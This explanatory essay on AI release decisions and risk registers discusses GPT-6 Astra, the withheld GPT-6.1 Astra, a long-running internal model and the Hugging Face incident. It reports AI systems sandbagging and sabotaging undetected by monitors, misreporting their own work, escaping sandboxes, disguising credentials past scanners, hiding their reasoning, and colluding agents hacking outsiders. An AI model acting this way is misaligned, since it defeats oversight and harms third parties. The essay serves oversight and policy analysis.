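The AI safety researcher Greenblatt goes further and considers safety cases bad for clear thinking. He thinks developers should concentrate on gathering evidence instead. Feakins and colleagues reply that a good safety case is a way of gathering evidence about risk throughout development, and that his criticism applies to safety cases written at the end. The reply is partly fair, but a team that gathers evidence throughout development can still look for evidence that favours release.

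Another remedy is a *risk case*, in which somebody sets out the reasons to think the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that authorities including Britain's Ministry of Defence have considered risk cases and rejected them. They also note that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases, so the rejection is weak evidence against using the two together. The invented company could try a risk case cheaply by having its paid attackers fill in the "doubt" column.

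Starting earlier would help, but an AI developer cannot explain its design as fully as an aircraft maker can. Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they studied, including nuclear power and aviation, combine estimates of probability with firm guarantees against certain events. Nobody can yet give such guarantees for AI models. Feakins and colleagues illustrate their approach with a safety case assembled from published research, but they do not test whether developers who follow the approach make better decisions.

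### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra involved most of the choices in the first table. The company did not classify its uncertainties as reducible or irreducible, so the classification here is an interpretation.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its model Astra had met its Critical threshold for hacking. The main unknown was what the model could do. A model meets the threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and continued testing.

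The uncertainty about Astra's ability was reducible, and OpenAI resolved it in 25 days. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks for known flaws. The score was hard to interpret because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two previously unknown flaws. When experts tested it on a well-protected browser, it broke out of the browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. Learning more had raised OpenAI's estimate of the risk, and on 1 September it concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold.

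It was also uncertain whether attackers could get past the safeguards and whether the model would do something harmful that nobody had asked for. More testing reduced both uncertainties somewhat. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of a set of hacking prompts written to get past its training, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But if each prompt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, at least one in ten attempts would get past the model's refusals about 59 per cent of the time, so OpenAI could not rely on refusals alone.

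OpenAI therefore added safeguards and restricted access. Software checks users' requests and applies stricter rules to accounts that look risky. Separate monitors watch for actions the user has not authorised and can stop them. OpenAI released Astra widely from 3 September, but at first only a small group of testers could use its most advanced hacking abilities. Organisations that defend computer systems were to get access next. This keeps the most dangerous abilities from most attackers while letting some defenders find flaws first.

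On the day of release, OpenAI disclosed a weakness in the monitors. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to write down incriminating reasoning, which the monitors depend on. When testers instructed the model to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly in tests without being caught, and it sometimes carried out sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI stressed that the model did these things under instruction, and that it broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor overall. But if Astra ever misbehaved without being instructed to, OpenAI would be relying on monitors that are less reliable for this model than for its predecessor.

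OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It gave no probability of harm, so outsiders cannot tell how close the decision was. On 9 September it expanded the discussion of limitations in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's safety tests, to say that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

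### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but in late September it decided not to. According to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, the model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without help, but internal tests showed that it had become worse in two ways. It did not always tell users truthfully what it had or had not done, and it sometimes went ahead without permission or used outside tools when this might be unsafe.

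In the case of OpenAI's halted rollout, tests had already found the fault. It was still uncertain how much harm the fault would do among millions of users, and whether further training would remove it or only hide it. Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, raised the second question in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. He said that training a model to do better on the tests that revealed a fault does not necessarily remove the cause, so a developer needs evidence that the improvement holds beyond those tests.

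OpenAI chose to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra and work on the safety of later models, which it expected to be even more capable. Studying and repairing a model is worth less if a better one will soon replace it, because the company has less time to benefit from the work. This could explain the decision, but OpenAI has not given it as its reason.

Andrea Baronchelli, a professor at City St George's, University of London, compared the release decision to a carmaker's. He said nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car knowing that its brakes sometimes fail, so it was peculiar to debate the same question about an AI agent. The comparison is persuasive about known faults, but it doesn't establish what failure rate is acceptable. All brakes fail occasionally, and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did release, still fails sometimes too. Baronchelli noted that the published information does not show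 how likely GPT-6.1 Astra was to cause harm.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite" meet the company's standard. OpenAI has not published the test scores behind that judgement or the score the model needed, so outsiders cannot check whether it set the standard before seeing the results. OpenAI probably lost something by giving up a launch the day before its annual conference for software developers, which is some evidence that the standard was real. Barez welcomed the decision but said that such choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary process.

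### Release as a way to learn

Some evidence about a model comes only from using it, so a developer can release it in stages and learn from each stage. OpenAI gave its own staff restricted access to Astra before making it more widely available inside the company. The monitoring system it built for them became the basis for the one it uses with customers.

How much a company can learn this way depends on what it is looking for. Suppose the invented company skips the search for a flaw and releases the model to vetted customers in July. A severe incident would then be so unlikely, even with a flaw, that a year without one would lower the chance of a flaw only from 10 to 9.9 per cent.

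Smaller failures are far more informative. Suppose that for every severe incident there are 1,000 lesser breaches that the company's monitors can detect. Among the vetted customers, it should then expect about one breach a year if the safeguards work and ten if there is a flaw. If three months pass without any, the chance of a flaw falls from 10 per cent to

(0.1 × e^(−2.5)) / (0.1 × e^(−2.5) + 0.9 × e^(−0.25)) ≈ 1.2 per cent

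This is better than the 2.2 per cent that a clean search would give, but it holds only if the monitors detect the breaches. If they miss most of them, three months without a detected breach is much weaker evidence.

The objection to learning by release is that other people bear the risk. In this example, three months of restricted release carry an expected harm of about £4.8 million (0.0019 × ¼ × £10 billion), and much of it would fall on people who are not customers. Unlike volunteers in a drug trial, the patients of a hospital that hackers attack have not agreed to take part. Meanwhile, the company gains the knowledge and the sales. A search in the company's own laboratory exposes far fewer people, so the company should do that first and use the release to learn what it cannot learn in the laboratory.

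Delaying a release also harms people if the model would have cured diseases or helped defenders repair their systems. OpenAI cites the benefit to defenders as a reason to release models that are good at hacking. This argument is stronger when defenders get access first than when everyone gets it at once, because an attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw.

A restricted release is easier to justify if the company can end it quickly and has decided beforehand what would make it do so. The invented company could set a rule that two breaches in three months end the trial. If the safeguards work, this rule would end the trial unnecessarily about 3 per cent of the time. If they have a flaw, it would end the trial about 71 per cent of the time and miss the flaw otherwise, so the company needs other evidence as well before it opens the model to everyone.

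### Whether keeping a model internal makes it safe

A developer can still use a model it withholds from release, so withholding may not be the safest choice. A dispute over this became public in November 2026. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article, cited more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the companies. They said many employees no longer believed that the most powerful unreleased models could be safely released. Some of these employees thought the companies should keep such models for internal use, and others wanted the companies to stop training new ones.

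The sources gave two technical reasons. The first was that training by reward can teach a model to get round safety restrictions if that earns a higher score. The second was that the most advanced internal models had sometimes hidden their reasoning or written misleading accounts of it for the monitors. Mills does not name the sources or give test results, and two dozen people may not be typical of either company's staff. But OpenAI's published findings on Astra support part of the second reason, since they show that monitoring had become harder in a model the company released.

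Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", because the company's responsibility begins in training and includes its own use of its models. This does not contradict the employees who favour internal use, since a model can be dangerous inside a company and still more dangerous outside it. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

Keeping a model internal prevents most misuse by outsiders, unless somebody steals it. It does much less to stop the model from acting without authorisation. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were running inside the company, and Mint reports that many of the known incidents involved internal models that OpenAI never planned to release. The invented company's risk model counts only attacks by outsiders on a released model, so it would omit this danger and show almost no risk from withholding the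 model.

Internal use can also create new risks. Business Standard reports the concern that as AI does more to build its successors, researchers will have less time to evaluate them. Outside researchers and customers cannot find faults in a model they cannot use. If only a few companies can use the most capable models, those companies gain power over everyone else. UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned on 23 November that AI was already moving power from states to a few companies and individuals.

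As a compromise, a company could sell a powerful model's results through products for business, science or mathematics, without giving customers the model itself. This would let the public share some of the benefits while the company controlled every request. Business Today notes researchers' warning that internal testing and use would still carry risks.

A decision to withhold a model needs its own entries in the risk register, covering what staff may use the model for, what it can connect to and who monitors it. Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* quotes Jain as saying that OpenAI wants its development to be safe inside the company too, but has "an extremely high bar" for models it ships to users. This suggests a lower standard for internal use. That may be reasonable for faults that would harm only users, such as a misleading report of finished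 work, but not for attacks on outsiders such as Hugging Face, which was not using the models that broke into its systems.

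## Monitoring after the decision and correcting the framework

Suppose the invented company releases its model to vetted customers at the end of July. Its register and risk model contain dozens of judgements that could turn out wrong, such as the 10 per cent chance of a missed flaw. If the company does not write them down as predictions before the release, people's memories of how much doubt they had will change to fit how the year went.

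### What to record at the decision

For each important assumption, the company records what it expects to see, what observation would require it to act (the trigger), and what action it would then take.

| Assumption | Prediction | Trigger | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The safeguards have no missed flaw (90 per cent likely) | About one detected breach a year | Two breaches in three months | End the trial |
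| Skilled users do at most twice as well as the testers | The model complies with at most 0.58 per cent of dangerous requests | A month above 1 per cent | Block that type of request; repeat the paid attacks |
| Testers brought out the model's full hacking ability | Customers find nothing the testers missed | A customer completes a task the testers thought beyond the model | Apply the stronger safeguards; retest |
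| The model respects its limits in staff's work | No attempt to get round a restriction | One attempt | Pause unsupervised work and find the cause |
| The monitors work | They catch 95 of every 100 violations that staff plant as a check | Fewer than 90, or any use without a monitor | Stop the use that nobody is monitoring |

The other rows depend on the last, because the company relies largely on its monitors to detect the triggers. Each trigger also needs one named person who can stop the activity and another who must approve the restart. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI drew up similar rules. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) promises triggers graded by severity and clearer authority to pause work, isolate systems, notify those affected and approve a restart.

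The choice of indicator matters as much as the trigger. When OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the incident, it found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed roughly constant, but the rate of the more serious kind had risen sharply. A programme that tracked only the overall rate would have seen no reason to act.

### OpenAI's long-running model

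OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work alone for very long periods. After OpenAI allowed limited, monitored internal use, the model began to do things that the company's earlier tests had not revealed.

In one case, OpenAI gave the model a public challenge to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only on the company's internal chat. The challenge's instructions asked for results on a public website. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its *sandbox*, the isolated environment in which it ran, and posted the results on the website. Earlier models had given up when they reached the sandbox's limits. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but several other participants had already seen the method and used it.

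In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using a credential, and the model disguised the credential to get it past the scanner. The model openly explained what it was doing. Each step could look acceptable on its own, and many controls on AI assistants check only one action at a time.

OpenAI paused access and built new tests from these failures. It trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session. It then replayed a small set of the earlier situations, and the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct. OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity, so it restored limited access.

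OpenAI did not publish the number of replays or catches, so the size of the improvement is unclear. The severity ratings are also debatable. In one missed case, the model issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on that machine. The command did no harm only because it timed out.

OpenAI has not published a register, so matching the case to one is an interpretation. The company limited and monitored the model's use, as if uncertainty about the model's general conduct in use could be reduced, but only after the decision. That was sensible. The missing entry was the narrower question of whether a model that works for days treats restrictions differently from one that works for minutes. OpenAI could probably have reduced that uncertainty before the decision by running longer tests, although it would have had a less clear idea of what to look for.

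Suppose a model has a 0.5 per cent chance in each hour of trying to get round a restriction. A hundred one-hour tests would have a 61 per cent chance of revealing no attempt, yet a single 40-hour task would have an 18 per cent chance of at least one. The invented company should therefore split its entry on the model's conduct in staff's work by length of task. It also needs an entry on whether safeguards that check actions one at a time can stop a harmful sequence.

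### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI published that account on 20 July 2026, the same day it linked its own agents to the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had been testing several models' hacking ability without the safeguards it uses for customers. The models escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's.

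OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. They were trying to satisfy a check that OpenAI's version of the test did not include.

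The incident could have been a chance failure, a possibility that nobody had listed, or a reducible uncertainty that nobody had studied. OpenAI's technical report leans towards chance, describing "a rare and unexpected confluence of events" involving impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents, but these conditions were not random. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

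OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which also made a rare event likely. If each of 20,000 agents had a one in 10,000 chance of starting such a message board, there would be an 86 per cent chance of at least one doing so. Agents had already exchanged messages in May, and they found a new way to do so within days of OpenAI clearing the first board in July. Gioino (2026) adds in *'We can't trust them completely'* that Anthropic's models hacked three companies during tests, also without the monitoring that Anthropic uses on its public versions. Chance may explain which agent started the board and on which day, but little else.

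The general danger was not new either. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which OpenAI and three other developers gave METR access, judged that agents inside the companies plausibly had the "means, motive, and opportunity" to start small rogue deployments, in which they would operate without the developer's authorisation. OpenAI's leaders may not have imagined that agents on separate tasks would pool their work, but in late May an internal team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June an alert led staff to the same kind of activity, and those on call advised that the test did not need to stop. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others.

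The evidence fits the third explanation best. Cheating had increased during the training runs behind the incident, but OpenAI measured the increase only afterwards. It already had software that monitored models' written reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This estimate may be optimistic, since OpenAI made it after studying the incident and improving its detection of that kind of behaviour.

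Some of the uncertainty would have remained even with better monitoring. The agents used flaws in the surrounding software that neither OpenAI nor the software's maker knew about, and no test can show that no such flaws remain. OpenAI now puts several independent barriers around risky work, so that one unknown flaw is not enough to get past them all. This is a form of margin, though OpenAI does not call it that.

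Outsiders have confirmed only part of this account. Wijk and colleagues spent six days on site, and OpenAI limited their review to events between 26 June and 13 July. They did not examine the earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's own response, so the evidence that best supports the third explanation comes from OpenAI alone. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR would want to know about such a case, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour or it emerged suddenly. A developer could have measured a gradual increase during training but would have found a sudden change harder to foresee.

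### Bad luck or a wrong risk model

The invented company's risk model gives a 1.8 per cent chance of a severe incident in the first year after a full release. If one happens, the company may have been unlucky. A programme that makes fifty independent predictions of this kind has about a 60 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the unlikely events.

To judge whether the risk model was wrong, the company has to compare it with an alternative. Suppose the analysts gave an 89 per cent chance to a rate of 0.01 incidents a year, a 10 per cent chance to a rate of 0.1 because they had missed a flaw, and a 1 per cent chance to a rate of one a year because they had misunderstood the danger altogether. By Bayes' theorem, at least one incident in the first year would raise the chance that they had misunderstood the danger from 1 to 26 per cent, though each of the other explanations would still be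 more likely. If the second year also brought at least one incident, the chance would rise to 80 per cent.

The result depends heavily on the starting figure. If the analysts had allowed only a 0.1 per cent chance that they had misunderstood the danger, the first incident would raise it to about 3 per cent. One rare event therefore seldom settles whether the risk model is wrong, because two careful teams could start from different figures and draw different conclusions from the same disaster.

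How an incident happened can be more informative than the fact that it did. If criminals get past the filter by a route already in the risk model, the company should revise its probabilities. But the risk model leaves out attacks by the company's own agents, which in effect gives those attacks a probability of zero. A single such attack would prove the risk model incomplete, although it would not show how often to expect another.

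The correction should match the fault. If a scenario was missing, the company adds it with a wide range of possible rates and looks for other estimates that relied on the same assumption. If somebody classified an entry wrongly, the company reclassifies it and checks similar entries. If an indicator passed its trigger and nobody acted, the estimates may have been sound, and the company has to change who receives the alert and who can stop the work.

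A series of incidents is much better evidence than a single one. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI, and that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". This is an allegation, not a court's finding. Calculating a rate from the 80 incidents would also require knowing what counted as an incident and how much the models were used.

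### Checking past estimates

A company can check its analysts' judgement sooner by scoring their predictions about common events. Suppose they made 40 independent predictions, each with 90 per cent confidence, about events such as when tests would finish or how often the filter would block honest users. About 36 should come true. If only 30 do, the analysts were almost certainly overconfident, because well-calibrated analysts would do that badly only about once in 200 times. The company would then have reason to widen every margin that depends on their judgement. A good score, however, would not prove that the analysts can estimate the risk of rare disasters.

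No published study appears to score AI developers' past risk estimates against what later happened. One obstacle is that developers rarely publish probabilities that could be scored, as OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra showed. METR's *Featured Research* lists three reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and May 2026, but a review written soon after a report comes too early to compare the report's estimates with later events.

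In May, METR expected the plausible robustness of rogue deployments to increase substantially "in the coming months", and the July attack seems to support this forecast. But METR gave no probability and did not define "substantially", so nobody can score the forecast.

### Cotra's case for open evidence

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, thinks much of the talk about checking developers' claims is premature. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too general for anyone to verify or disprove. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model would undermine human control, and a model that does well on alignment tests may only have learned to do well on them. Cotra therefore wants companies and outside investigators to produce much more concrete evidence first, and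 to publish as much of it as possible.

She gives three reasons for publication. Competitors learn about one another's methods mainly from public documents, because private exchanges are socially and legally difficult. Scientists outside the companies, who gain far less than employees do from rapid development, could take part in setting standards. Readers could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to choose a friendly evaluator.

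*Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), from Apollo Research, which tests models for hidden misconduct, puts more weight on verification and proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify developers' safety claims. The two approaches can work together, since a company that has to state a claim precisely must also decide what evidence would count against it. But Cotra is right that the evidence has to be open. If a company states that its monitors would detect sabotage and an evaluator replies only that it agrees, readers cannot check whether either is right.

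Developers have reasons to keep some evidence confidential. Details of a weakness can help attackers until somebody fixes it, and details of training can help competitors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors ask for time to fix problems before publication. The security reason is strong but usually temporary. Commercial secrecy can last indefinitely, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company is using it to hide something embarrassing.

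In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI allowed the researchers to quote only thirty excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning, to protect its intellectual property. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where their report notes it. They also disclose that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some drafting and editing decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. Cotra accepts that full openness is impossible, and notes that the team published its methods but not its prompts or code.

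### Evaluators inside the companies

One compromise is to let outside evaluators work inside a company, see confidential material and publish what they can. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to give such *embedded evaluators* employee-like access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

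By mid-October Anthropic had given six METR researchers employee-level access. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell welcomes the step but objects that six people cannot audit a leading AI company. He expects that they would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents and would leave some unread.

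OpenAI announced its first four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will look for misconduct in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. Apollo will send six people for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week study of how well OpenAI's alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception. Goodfire will analyse the models' inner workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

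These terms would let outsiders examine training records, which the Hugging Face investigation left out. But Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can often approve the teams' members and choose which employees they meet. OpenAI may also withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical infeasibility.

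Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the terms fall short of the September pledge. The publication rules he quotes for Apollo are better than a simple veto. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removal affects its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

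An embedded evaluator could also provide the missing check on past estimates. The invented company could give the evaluator a dated copy of its predictions and triggers in July and let the evaluator publish a score a year later. The score could omit confidential details and still show how often the predictions were right and whether the company acted each time an indicator passed its trigger.
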